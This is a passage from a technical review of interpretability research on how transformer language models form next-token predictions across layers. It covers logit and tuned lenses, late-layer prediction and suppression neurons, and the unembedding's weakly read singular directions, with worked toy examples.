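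A further test on Pythia 160M replaced the ten most important directions with values from a different text and compared how the lens's predictions and the model's predictions changed. The changes were more similar in later layers, and somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

### Iterative refinement as a testable claim

Belrose and colleagues interpret the smooth curves as iterative refinement, in which each layer makes a small improvement to a running prediction. The idea comes from work on image classifiers with residual connections. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave it a precise form. Let 𝓛(h) be the loss that results from reading out the state h directly. For a small update F,

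𝓛(h + F) ≈ 𝓛(h) + F · ∂𝓛/∂h

The gradient ∂𝓛/∂h points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Applying the formula layer after layer shows that the final loss is roughly the loss at an early layer plus the sum of the dot products between each subsequent update and the gradient. Training reduces the final loss, so it should favour updates with a negative dot product, which point against the gradient. The error in the approximation grows with the square of the update's size, so the argument holds only if updates are small.

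Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this on networks that classify small photographs. The cosine between update and gradient was negative for every block of layers, and most negative for the higher blocks, which also tended to change the state least. The higher blocks often corrected the classification of images that had been just on the wrong side of a decision boundary. But in two of the four networks, the first few blocks changed the state by up to twice its own length, and removing them made accuracy collapse. The researchers concluded that low blocks build new representations and high blocks refine them, so they did not claim that iterative refinement describes a whole network.

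In an appendix, Belrose and colleagues repeated the gradient test on Pythia 6.9B. At every layer the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, but random vectors of the same dimension rarely reach 0.0006. They also removed each layer in turn and found that only removing the first did serious damage, as one would expect if each of the others contributes a small step.

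The consistent sign is good evidence that updates tend to reduce the loss, but much weaker evidence that this is most of what they do. At a cosine of 0.05, only 0.25% of an update's squared length lies along the gradient. That small part could still account for most of the improvement if the loss is steep in that direction, but the test does not explain the other 99.75%. The comparison with random vectors also exaggerates how unusual these cosines are, because hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others, and vectors that vary mostly along the same few directions have larger cosines by chance.

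The condition that updates must be small is also doubtful near the output, where Lombardo and colleagues found that updates grow sharply. The first-order argument is therefore least reliable in the late layers, where hidden states converge.

Iterative refinement is closely related to readout alignment. If we ignore the final normalisation, the direction that reduces the loss fastest is the correct token's row of the unembedding minus the average of all rows, weighted by their current probabilities. A layer that follows this direction moves the state toward the correct token's row and away from its competitors' rows, which is readout alignment in small steps. An attractor would also require the state to return to its path after a disturbance, which reducing the loss on every ordinary prompt does not guarantee.

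### Newer models

Measurements on more recent open models support late refinement but suggest that it is less smooth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. From about the middle of the network, the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the final output fell, and the lens's top five tokens increasingly matched the model's. At the same depth, the layers' updates became smaller relative to the residual stream and began to reinforce its existing content, whereas earlier updates had tended to erase it.

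They also found support that does not depend on a lens. When they skipped a layer in the second half, later layers computed nearly the same updates as before and predictions at later positions hardly changed, but the current prediction suffered about as much as when they skipped an earlier layer. We would expect this if late layers make separate adjustments to the current prediction. Such independence fits poorly with strong attractor dynamics, in which later layers should push a displaced state back. However, the experiment only removed a layer's own update, so it cannot replace a perturbation test that pushes the state in arbitrary directions.

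Predictions change by very unequal amounts from one layer to the next. In a comparison of 50 models, *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) treats each layer's logit-lens output as a separate model. The divergence between adjacent layers had a median of 3.0 bits per byte and a standard deviation of 13, so a few of the changes must be very large.

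On multiple-choice questions, one layer can account for most of the change. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, tracked how the logit lens ranked the four answer letters in four models. These are the results for three of them on 100 questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge:

| Model | Layer of the jump | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy |
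|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

Before the jump, accuracy is close to the 25% expected from guessing. The paper describes the layer where the jump occurs as fixed for each model. In Qwen it was the same on all four question sets, but in Llama it moved from layer 18 to layer 23 on graduate-level science questions.

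A jump in the logit lens doesn't necessarily mean that the model selected its answer at that layer. The state may already have contained the answer in another format, like the rotated Paris state, and the layer may only have converted it. The cliffs that Coskun and colleagues found are some evidence against this, because the grouping of states by answer letter also sharpened there. A rotation preserves all distances, so if the layers had only rotated the states, the groups should have been equally clear before and after each cliff.

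The prediction also doesn't always approach its final form steadily. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short stories about family relations that end just before a word such as "grandson". In GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models, the logit lens showed very high probability on family words from about two-thirds of the way through the layers. But the distribution, which had been narrowing, spread out again in the final layers. This matters for the proposed stage of residual sharpening. The pattern was most extreme in Phi-4-Reasoning. On the longest stories, the lens gave the right answer up to 50% of the time at intermediate layers, while the final output was right only 10% of the time. The researchers suspect that this is partly because they did not use the prompt format the model was trained to expect.

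Instruction tuning, which trains a base model further to follow requests, also changes when predictions settle. *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions at positions where both were about equally confident in their final prediction. The instruction-tuned versions' late-layer predictions were further from their final ones, by 0.43 nats with the logit lens and 0.76 with the tuned lens (a nat is about 1.44 bits). These versions also changed their top token more often in the remaining layers, a measure that does not use the final distribution.

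Zhou then exchanged feed-forward networks between the two versions. Putting the tuned model's late networks into the base model increased the late divergence by 0.34 nats, and the reverse reduced it by 0.51. A random change of matched size had almost no effect. A follow-up with different choices of layers confirmed the reduction, but the increase shrank to 0.07 nats, which is not distinguishable from zero. Late weights influence how soon a prediction settles, but the experiment does not show whether they align states with the readout or contract them.

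When a prediction appears to form also depends on the lens. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that logit-lens readings in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, still fluctuate between layers 25 and 32. The paper's "geometric lens", which passes a state through the remaining layers without input from other positions, is stable once it reaches the correct token. Lombardo and colleagues report an even larger gap in two 32-billion-parameter models. From layer 1, a trained lens ranks the token the model finally predicts first at about 20% of positions, while the logit lens almost never does so until the last phase.

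### What a converging curve proves

At the last layer, the logit lens is the same as the model's readout, so its divergence from the model's output must be zero there. For the same reason, the lens predictions for two prompts with the same output distribution must match at the last layer, whatever the earlier layers do. Only the timing and shape of the convergence are therefore informative about how predictions form.

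Hidden states can differ even when the logit lens gives similar predictions for them. In the toy example with a third number that the unembedding ignores, the logit lens gives Paris 95% for one prompt and 93% for the other after the late layer, but the states are still 48° apart. A reader of nostalgebraist's post also pointed out that KL divergence is not a distance. It changes when the two distributions are swapped, and it can be larger between two distributions than the sum of the divergences going through a third. A smoothly falling KL curve therefore does not show a smooth path through any space, including the space of hidden states.

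States can also become readable without moving closer together. Suppose the states for both Paris prompts already pointed in the same direction early on, at (−6, 8) and (−3, 4) in the rotated format. If a later layer turned both by 90°, the logit lens's prediction would change from Rome to Paris for both prompts, but the angle between the states would stay zero. Readout alignment explains convergence only if the states were still apart when the alignment began, and applying a lens to one prompt at a time cannot show whether they were.

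Another difficulty with the tuned lens is that it is trained to match the model's final output, so it partly makes up for what later layers have yet to compute. Curth and colleagues wanted to know how close a state was to being readable, so they chose the logit lens instead. In the extreme case where a state contained no information about the next token, the best translator would ignore it and always output the model's average prediction, which favours common words.

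This possibility complicates a finding in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025). With the tuned lens, more than 75% of the top tokens at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B were among the ten most common tokens in the language, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Across four models, later layers replaced about 60 to 80% of the early top tokens. Gupta and colleagues call the early readings statistical guesses by the model. They may equally be the best predictions a trained translator can produce from a state with little context in it, even if no later layer uses them as guesses.

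Still, the tuned lens can reveal more than the final output it was trained to match. When Belrose and colleagues prompted BLOOM and GPT-Neo models with worked examples that had wrong answers, the lens's predictions at an intermediate layer were more accurate than the models' final answers. Gupta and colleagues also checked the lens against an intervention, in which they replaced Pythia-6.9B's hidden state at one layer of a multiple-choice question with the state from a film-review prompt. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a late one. The change came at about the depth where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top.

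Another way to reduce the circularity is to score the lens against a known correct answer. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) does this for Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4 and Llama 3 models, using sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes whose true next-token probabilities can be calculated. This distinguishes progress toward the correct distribution from progress toward the model's own output, although the translator still learns from the model.

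Average accuracy can also rise gradually when individual predictions change abruptly. If 24 tokens each switch from a wrong prediction to the right one in a single step, but each at a different layer, their average accuracy rises in a straight line. Such an average would also hide GPT-2's late recovery of "plasma". Showing that individual predictions are refined gradually would require curves for single tokens, and the multiple-choice results suggest that many of those curves contain jumps.

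Lens curves are mainly evidence about readout alignment rather than attractor dynamics. The logit lens measures how well a state matches each row of the unembedding, so when its output approaches the model's final output, we observe almost directly that states are aligning with the readout. But it shows only what the unembedding can read from a state. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that information that later layers depend on may never appear among the top tokens. Contraction in directions that have little effect on the logits would not show up either.

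In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) draws on earlier work to argue that the last few layers write the prediction into the stream as new content rather than turning the existing content toward it. Either process would produce the same logit-lens curve. If Oskin is right, the hidden states of prompts with the same next token become more alike because they all receive a similar large addition, while their earlier differences remain, like the 3 and −3 in the toy example.

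## What do the last layers do to the prediction?

Researchers describe the last layers either as mostly removing leftover features and unlikely tokens, or as mostly writing the predicted token into the residual stream. The difference matters for convergence because only removal would shrink the distance between two prompts' states.

### Four proposed stages

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed the clearing-away description as part of a larger scheme. They studied 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and divided the work of the layers into four stages:

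1. Detokenization: the early layers join word pieces and neighbouring words into units such as names.
2. Feature engineering: the next layers build up features of meaning but make little progress toward the next token.
3. Prediction ensembling: from about the midpoint, many components together convert those features into candidate tokens.
4. Residual sharpening: the last few layers remove features that have become obsolete, push down improbable tokens and adjust the model's confidence.

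Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer can belong to several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. In the conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), they call the whole scheme a hypothesis. Residual sharpening is its most speculative part. They infer it mainly from the kinds of neurons that appear near the output and from a general fall in the entropy of logit-lens predictions.

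### Prediction and suppression neurons

A feed-forward network contains thousands of neurons. When one of them is active, it adds a multiple a of its own fixed vector, w_out, to the residual stream. If we set the final normalisation aside, its direct effect on the logits is

a · W_U w_out

where W_U is the unembedding. The product W_U w_out is a list with one number per vocabulary token, and it depends only on the model's weights. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, classified neurons by the shape of this list, using two statistics:

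skew = average of ((x − μ)/σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((x − μ)/σ)⁴

Here x runs over the numbers in the list, μ is their mean and σ their standard deviation. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. High kurtosis means the neuron affects a few tokens far more than the rest, and the sign of the skew shows whether it raises or lowers those tokens. Suppose a neuron raises 10 tokens out of 1,000 by the same amount and leaves the others alone. Its kurtosis is 98 and its skew is 9.8, which makes it a prediction neuron. If it lowers the 10 tokens instead, its kurtosis is the same but its skew is −9.8, which makes it a suppression neuron.

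The tokens a neuron affects are often related. One GPT-2 neuron lowers the probability of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Others promote or suppress second-person pronouns or single digits. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that suppression neurons tend to come in later layers than prediction neurons.

Lad and colleagues found the same order in their 16 models. Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint, peak at about 85% of the depth and then decline. Suppression neurons increase sharply near the end and outnumber prediction neurons in the last few layers. Both kinds are a minority even where they are most common, making up at most about 3% of a layer's neurons in GPT-2, 10% in Pythia and 25% in Phi. The norm of the feed-forward networks' output also grows toward the last layers in all 16 models, so their output has more influence there.

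Looped models run one block of layers several times, then run a final block once. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that most of these models have their prediction and suppression neurons mainly in the final block. One exception, Ouro, also has them in the repeated block, so the first layers of that block have to convert the state back out of a token-like format at the start of each new loop. This suggests that turning the state into a token prediction is a separate step that models tend to do last.

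Classifying neurons by their weights alone doesn't show how often or how strongly they fire. The word "suppression" can also mislead, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. In a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, lowering the logits of 10 tokens by 1 gives the same probabilities as raising the other 990 by 1. A late layer with many suppression neurons therefore isn't necessarily erasing anything that earlier layers stored.

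### Deleting, swapping and repeating layers

Lad and colleagues also tested four GPT-2 and four Pythia models by either deleting a layer, so that the state passed to the next layer unchanged, or swapping it with its neighbour. The models usually kept 72 to 95% of their original top-token accuracy. In the middle of the network, swapping layers did less harm than deleting them. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model.

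Interventions on the last layer also tended to do serious damage, but the models differed. In some, swapping the last two layers produced predictions of very high entropy. The GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

The entropy of the prediction is zero when one token has all the probability. In the two-number toy model, the late layer lowers it from 0.76 to 0.50 bits for the France prompt and from 1.08 to 0.50 bits for the Eiffel Tower prompt.

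Deleting the last layer is the same as applying the logit lens one layer early, since in both cases the readout acts on the second-to-last state. The deletion therefore only confirms that the last layer changes the readable prediction a great deal. Swapping the last two layers also tests whether the last layer is a small refinement like those before it. If it were, the swap should do little harm, as it does in the middle of the network. In the models that the swap broke, the last layer must depend on the previous layer changing the state first.

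In the most direct test of sharpening, Lad and colleagues took blocks of five consecutive layers and ran each layer in the block twice. When the block was in the second half of the network, the final distribution consistently had lower entropy than in the original model. Repeating layers at about 80 to 90% of the depth even improved benchmark scores. But the lower entropy fits both descriptions of the last layers, because running prediction neurons twice would also narrow the distribution. The result does show that the states had not reached a fixed point of the repeated layers, since running those layers again would then have changed nothing.

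### Sharpening that flattens

Despite the name of the last stage, distributions often stop narrowing before the output. In some of the Pythia models that Lad and colleagues studied, the entropy of the logit-lens prediction rises again at the end. Curth and colleagues saw the same late rise on their family stories and suggest that the final layers may be improving calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. They point to an earlier study of factual recall in which the final layer counteracted overconfidence.

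The "sharpening" stage can therefore flatten the output distribution. Both effects could count as adjusting confidence, but saying that the stage may either raise or lower entropy is a much weaker claim than saying it must lower it. The more specific claim is that late layers remove losing candidates, and two pieces of evidence go against it.

The first comes from a single task. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a search for late feed-forward networks that carry out a separate suppression step. The researchers copied the networks' outputs from one run of the model into another and measured how the answer changed. They found that the networks in layers 27, 28 and 31 reinforced a decision that attention had already written. They did not find suppression in layers 28 to 35, where they had expected it.

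Oskin offers broader evidence from six models, adding up how strongly each model's components pushed for different tokens in each prediction. The token that lost at a position still had 63 to 84% of the winner's net push, and a competitor drawn from the model's top fifty had 43 to 79%, while a random token had none. Losing candidates therefore keep most of their support but lose because the winner has more, and softmax turns a modest lead in logits into a large lead in probability.

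This evidence doesn't refute residual sharpening, since suppression neurons could still be lowering the scores of tokens that would otherwise have scored even higher. But it suggests that removal is a small part of what the last layers do.

### Writing the winning token

Lombardo and colleagues trained a tuned lens for every layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models. They studied the lenses' weights rather than their token predictions, focusing on the matrix A in each translator, (I + A)h + b, where I is the identity matrix and h is the hidden state. They applied a singular value decomposition to A, which ranks directions of the hidden state by how strongly A acts on them, and kept the top k. They treat the space spanned by these directions as where the layer holds its information about the next token.

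They then compared the spaces of neighbouring layers:

s(l) = (1/k) Σ cos θ_r

The principal angles θ_1 to θ_k extend the angle between two lines to spaces with more dimensions. A score of 1 means that two layers use the same space, and 0 means that their spaces are perpendicular. In all eight models, the score rose, stayed high for most of the network and fell near the end. Splitting each curve at its two bends gave three phases, which took up 20%, 59% and 21% of the depth on average. The final phase's share had a standard deviation of 8.6 percentage points across models, but its number of layers was almost the same in shallow and deep models, while the middle phase had more layers in deeper models.

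Lombardo and colleagues interpret the final fall in similarity as a sign that the space is turning toward the unembedding, but this is hard to conclude from the score alone. A state needs no correction at the last layer, so A should approach zero. Because the score ignores the size of A, it could be comparing leading directions that are mostly noise, which would also lower the similarity between neighbouring layers.

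Their other measurements do not depend on the lens matrix. The logit lens ranked the model's final token first at only 3 to 10% of positions in the middle phase, but at 30 to 50% in the last phase. In seven of the eight models, the long updates of the last phase were also lower in rank, meaning that the updates at different positions spread over fewer directions. Feed-forward networks contributed more than attention in every model. These findings support their account of the last phase as a few strong writes.

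Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, asked whether the winning token becomes readable because the layers turn the existing state or because they add something new. Oskin trained nine 12-layer models of GPT-2 size, five of which turned out usable, and looked for the rotation R that best carried the states X before layers 8 to 11 onto the states Y after them:

minimise ‖XR − Y‖ over all rotations R

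The best rotation accounted for only 38% of the change, and 64% of the resulting state was new content that no such rotation of the old state supplied. The states also grew 1.74 times longer, and a rotation cannot change length. As a control, Oskin inserted a known rotation into a network, and the method recovered it completely.

The late feed-forward networks produced almost all of the answer, about a third of it in the final layer. No single update aligned fully with the answer. Measured in logits, the angle between feed-forward updates and the final prediction was about 85° through most of the network and still about 55° at the end. The parts of the updates that favoured the answer added up across layers, while the parts that favoured other tokens largely cancelled. At 39% of positions, the final top token did not rank first until the last layer.

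These models are small, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger ones. But Lombardo and colleagues also find a strong late contribution from feed-forward networks in models with up to 32 billion parameters.

Oskin also found a reason the answer appears so late. Attention averages vectors from many positions, so if those vectors already pointed toward output tokens, it would blend the predictions of different positions. When Oskin rotated by 10° toward the readout the vectors that attention averages, the model's loss rose 64 times as much as it did under a random rotation of the same size. Without averaging, when each position kept its own rotated vector, the two rotations did almost equal damage. The states therefore have to stay away from the output directions while attention is still mixing them, which explains the timing of readout alignment without attractors.

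### Which way do late updates point?

Several groups have measured the angle between a layer's update and the hidden state it is added to. A negative cosine suggests that the layer erases existing content, a positive cosine suggests that it strengthens that content, and a cosine near zero suggests that it adds something new. Their results seem to conflict. Some groups report that updates align increasingly with the state in late layers, while others report that updates are nearly perpendicular to the state at every layer.

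| Source | Models and text | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csordás and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, school mathematics | Average cosine | Turns from negative to positive near the middle |
| Curth and colleagues | Five families of models, family stories | Average cosine, without the final layer | Near zero in the middle, then rising; reversed in Phi-1 |
| Lombardo and colleagues | Eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models, mixed text | Average size of the cosine, ignoring its sign | Small everywhere, but largest in the last phase in all eight |

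The results are compatible, because a cosine can increase and still be small. If it rose from 0.02 to 0.15, both "increasingly aligned" and "nearly perpendicular" would be true, since a cosine of 0.15 still corresponds to an angle of 81°. The measures also treat signs differently. Lombardo and colleagues' measure gives the same value for a layer that erases with a cosine of −0.1 and one that strengthens with a cosine of 0.1, so they could not have seen the change from erasing to strengthening.

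This change of sign is regular enough that *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) uses it to mark a model's effective depth. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, found a related pattern by measuring how quickly the similarity between layers falls with the distance between them. In 15 of 16 measurements, the layers were more similar than they would be if their updates were all perpendicular to each other, mostly because updates in different layers were correlated. So layers repeat part of what earlier layers wrote, even though each update is mostly new.

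Late updates shrink in one set of measurements and grow in another for a similar reason. Csordás and colleagues divided the length of each update by the length of the state, which grows with depth, while Lombardo and colleagues measured the update alone. In Llama, even the relative size rises again in the last few layers. Curth and colleagues left the final layer out of their plots because its contribution was so large that it hid everything else. The "late layers" in these papers thus include many layers that make small adjustments, followed by a few that make large writes. Most of the evidence for increasing alignment comes from the layers that make small adjustments.

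An update that points along the state does not necessarily improve the prediction. In the three-number toy model, the Eiffel Tower state (4, 3, −3) gives Paris 92.6%. Adding (4, 3, −3) again doubles the length of the state, but the final normalisation undoes this and Paris stays at 92.6%. Adding (4, 3, 0) instead strengthens only the part that the readout uses, and Paris rises to 94.8%. Both updates have a large positive cosine with the state (1 and 0.86), but only the second is readout alignment, so a large cosine is not enough to establish readout alignment.

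Csordás and colleagues mention two further limits. Models probably store many features in overlapping directions, so a positive cosine doesn't necessarily mean that a particular feature got stronger. If a layer writes new features while it strengthens old ones, the cosine shows only the strengthening.

### Confidence without convergence

In the original toy example, entropy fell for both prompts as the angle between their states closed, but a layer can also reduce the angle while making the model less confident. For example, one more layer could add (0, 0, 10) to both of the three-number states after the late layer, (8, 6, 3) and (4, 3, −3). The third number has no direct effect on the unembedding's output, but increasing its size makes the normalisation scale down the other two, so the probability of Paris drops from 95% and 93% to 83% and 82%. Meanwhile, the angle between the states falls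 from 48° to 2°, although the distance between them before normalisation stays the same.

Real models have components that could do this. Gurnee and colleagues found a small set of neurons in GPT-2 that change the entropy of the whole distribution through the final normalisation, instead of promoting particular tokens. A late rise or fall in entropy therefore doesn't show that states are moving apart or together.

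Suppression neurons are more directly relevant to convergence, but only within the output directions, because the method identifies them by their effect on the logits. They could make the hidden states of two prompts with the same top token more alike. If "light" is a rival to "Paris" after the Eiffel Tower prompt but not after the France prompt, a neuron that suppresses "light" after the first prompt removes one difference between the two states, which would be convergence through the readout. Lad and colleagues also suggest that late layers remove obsolete features in general, which could make states more alike outside the output directions. Counting suppression neurons cannot test this, because a neuron that removed such a feature would have little effect on the logits and the method would not identify it.

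The spread of the states themselves gives a mixed picture. Oskin estimated how many dimensions the states at all positions occupy, using the participation ratio

PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

where each λ_i is the variance of the states along one of their principal directions. It equals 1 if all the variance lies along a single direction and rises as the variance spreads out. In the GPT-2-size models it was around 10 in the middle of the network and 70 or more at the final layer. So the last layers do not squeeze all states into a small region. They spread them out, as one would expect if states with different predictions have to end up in different places.

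States with the same prediction could still move closer together within that wider spread. The strong, low-rank updates that Lombardo and colleagues found make this plausible, because prompts that need the same token would probably receive similar updates. Checking this would require grouping positions by predicted token, which they did not do.

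## Which directions of a hidden state does the prediction depend on?

In the toy model, we could distinguish the two explanations by leaving out the two numbers that the unembedding uses and checking whether the third still converges. Trained models have no such unused number. Their predictions depend strongly on some directions of the hidden state and weakly on others, so any split between used and unused directions is a matter of degree. A common way of ranking the directions also puts some of the most important ones last.

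### The unembedding ignores almost nothing

The obvious way to separate the directions that affect the prediction from those that don't is to use the null space of the unembedding, the set of directions in which a state can move without changing any difference between logits. The toy model had such a direction simply because its three tokens give only two independent logit differences, too few to determine a state of three numbers. If we add a fourth token, Berlin, with the row (0, 0, 0.1), the null direction disappears, because increasing the third number now slightly raises Berlin's logit relative to those of the other cities.

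In real models, the vocabulary has far more tokens than the hidden state has numbers. GPT-2 Small has 50,257 tokens and states of 768 numbers, and Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256 tokens and states of 4,096. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) gives a general limit on how many independent directions of the state can affect the output distribution, which is the smaller of the state's dimension and the vocabulary size minus one. In both models the state's dimension is smaller, so a null direction need not exist.

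The final normalisation removes a small part of the hidden state. GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the state's entries, so adding the same amount to every entry has no effect. This removes one of the 768 directions in GPT-2 Small. Llama and Qwen use a version without this subtraction. Both versions also cancel the state's length, which removes changes along the state's own direction, but that direction differs from prompt to prompt.

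### Ranking directions with the singular value decomposition

Since almost every direction has some effect, researchers rank directions by how strongly the unembedding reads them. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, first multiplies the normalisation's learned weights into the unembedding. Xu then subtracts the average row from every row, which removes any shift shared by all logits. For the Pythia models, Xu also drops the direction that LayerNorm removes. The singular value decomposition splits the resulting matrix W, the centred unembedding, into separate channels:

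W = Σ σ_i a_i v_iᵀ

Each v_i is a direction of the hidden state, at right angles to the others. Each a_i is a pattern of logit changes across the vocabulary, scaled to length 1. A step of length 1 along v_i moves the logits by σ_i a_i, so the singular value σ_i measures how far they move. It is small when the vocabulary's rows, taken together, hardly vary along v_i. In the toy model with Berlin added, the singular values are 2.26, 1.63 and 0.08.

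In some models, the output projection nearly has a null space. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that its singular values in GPT-2 Small drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th of 768. They suspect the cause is dropout, which randomly sets parts of the state to zero during training and so encourages the model to store information redundantly. In two copies of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout, the copy trained with it had lower singular values, and the gap was largest for the last ten or so.

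Most of the newer models have no such drop. Xu sorted the directions of ten models into 20 bands of equal size. The largest singular value in the bottom band, the weakest 5% of directions, was always within 0.3% of the next larger value. The squared values in that band averaged 31 to 41% of the overall average. Only the two Qwen models had any near-zero values there, two in one and three in the other. A 5% cut-off, which Cancedda (2024) used in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, is therefore a convention and does not mark a natural boundary.

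### A small change in the logits can decide the prediction

Xu tested whether the bottom band of the state has as little effect on the prediction as it seems to. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), for example, describes the last singular directions as holding much of the residual stream's length while having little direct effect on the next token.

The ten models were seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. For each of 1,024 web texts, Xu took the final hidden state at the 128th token and replaced its component in the bottom band with the average component from 512 other texts. This erases only what distinguishes the text in those directions. For comparison, Xu made the same kind of replacement in randomly chosen sets of directions and rescaled each change to the same length.

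The squared distance the logits moved was only 9 to 29% as large as under the random changes. Yet the KL divergence between the old and new predictions was several times larger in every model, for example 3.5 times in Qwen3-8B and 4.1 times in Qwen3-1.7B. The top token changed in 25 to 48% of texts, compared with 10 to 29% under random changes.

The two measures disagree because they count tokens differently. If δℓ_t is the change in the centred logit of token t, and p_t is the token's probability, then

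D = Σ (δℓ_t)²

F = ½ Σ p_t (δℓ_t − m)²

where m is the average change, weighted by probability. D is the logit distance and counts every token equally. F, the Fisher term, approximates the KL divergence for small changes and counts almost only the tokens that have a real chance of coming next.

Xu's example is the sentence "She poured the milk into the", which a model might continue with "cup" or "glass" with equal probability. Suppose a change raises the logit of "cup" by ε and lowers that of "glass" by ε. The logit distance D is ε² + ε² = 2ε². The average change m is zero, so the Fisher term F is ½(½ε² + ½ε²) = ε²/2. With ε = 0.2, D is 0.08, F is 0.02, and the even split becomes 60% to 40%. The same change to two tokens with a probability of 0.1% each gives the same D, but F is 500 times smaller.

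For a step along a single direction v_i, the singular value multiplies D and F by the same factor, so it cancels out of their ratio, which is half the probability-weighted variance of a_i. A direction with a small singular value can therefore still affect the prediction a great deal relative to its size, if the few plausible tokens differ along it.

In these models, the difference between the two most probable tokens lies disproportionately in the bottom band. Xu took the difference between the two tokens' unembedding rows and measured the share of its squared length in that band. The share was 18 to 28% at the 8th and 32nd tokens of web texts, compared with 5% for a random direction. Frequent words explain most of this. Pairs of tokens drawn by their average probability had 7 to 11 times the share of pairs drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, and the actual leading candidates had 1.3 to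 1.6 times the share of the probability-weighted pairs. A direction's squared singular value is a sum over all 50,000 tokens, and a few hundred common words add little to it. The directions that distinguish these words can therefore have low singular values, even though the model constantly has to choose between them.

A test at higher softmax temperatures also supported this explanation. Raising the temperature flattens the prediction and spreads the weight in F over more tokens, so the bottom band should lose its special importance. At a temperature of 8, the effect of bottom-band changes on the prediction fell to between 9 and 30% of the effect of random changes, close to the ratio for logit distance.

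The effect is very uneven across texts. The prediction changed more than it did under random changes in only 47 to 68% of texts, and the typical text showed almost no extra loss. Most of the total extra loss came from the tenth of texts where it was largest. The result also conflicts with an earlier finding, reported for the hallucination-detection method HARP, that removing similar directions hardly changed the ranking of the top tokens. When Xu repeated the HARP removal in Llama-3.1-8B, the original top token stayed first in 47% of texts, against 68% for random removals of equal length. The two evaluations used different prompts and scoring, which may explain the disagreement.

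One and two layers before the end, the bottom band already holds about 8 to 33% of the variation between hidden states, more than its 5% share of the directions. It also contains much of the difference between "cup" and "glass", so prompts with the same leading candidates could converge there through readout alignment alone. If researchers removed the other 95% of the directions and found that same-output states still drew together in the bottom band, this would not show that the convergence is unrelated to the readout.

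### Confidence and attention sinks

Models also use weakly read directions in ways that do not depend on the difference between candidates. Stolfo and colleagues studied the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues had found to change the entropy of GPT-2's predictions. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, these neurons write almost entirely into the dozen or so near-null directions. Their output weights are unusually large, which is surprising because training penalises large weights and these neurons barely affect the logits.

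Stolfo and colleagues suspected that entropy neurons act through the final normalisation. They fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the effect on the loss twice, once as usual and once with the normalisation's scale held constant. The two effects were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed substantially for the six entropy neurons, some of which lost most of their effect when the scale was held constant. The scale accounted for about 80% of the effect of such neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma models.

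The entropy neurons seem to limit the model's confidence. When a passage of 100 tokens appears twice in a row, GPT-2 becomes very confident during the second copy. Preventing one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average made the model even more confident, lowering the entropy by up to 70%. In natural text with shorter repeats, the reduction was at most 20%.

So a direction that the unembedding ignores, like the third number in the toy model, can still affect the readout through normalisation alone. Xu's result does not depend on this effect, because the main experiment held the normalisation scale fixed, and recomputing the scale made little difference. The result is also consistent with Stolfo and colleagues, who treated the last 12 directions of GPT-2 Small, or the last 1% in LLaMA2 7B, as the null space, while Xu's band covers 5%. The last few directions can have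 almost no direct effect on the logits even if the band as a whole separates the leading candidates.

Weakly read directions also distort measurements of the angle between states, because they can hold much of a state's length. For the unembedding without centring or normalisation weights, the 5% of directions it reads most weakly held 24% of the squared length of the final normalised state in Llama-3.1-8B, 47% in Qwen3-1.7B and 69% in Qwen3-8B. If much of that component is the same for every prompt, it raises the cosine between any two states, even when they lead to different predictions.

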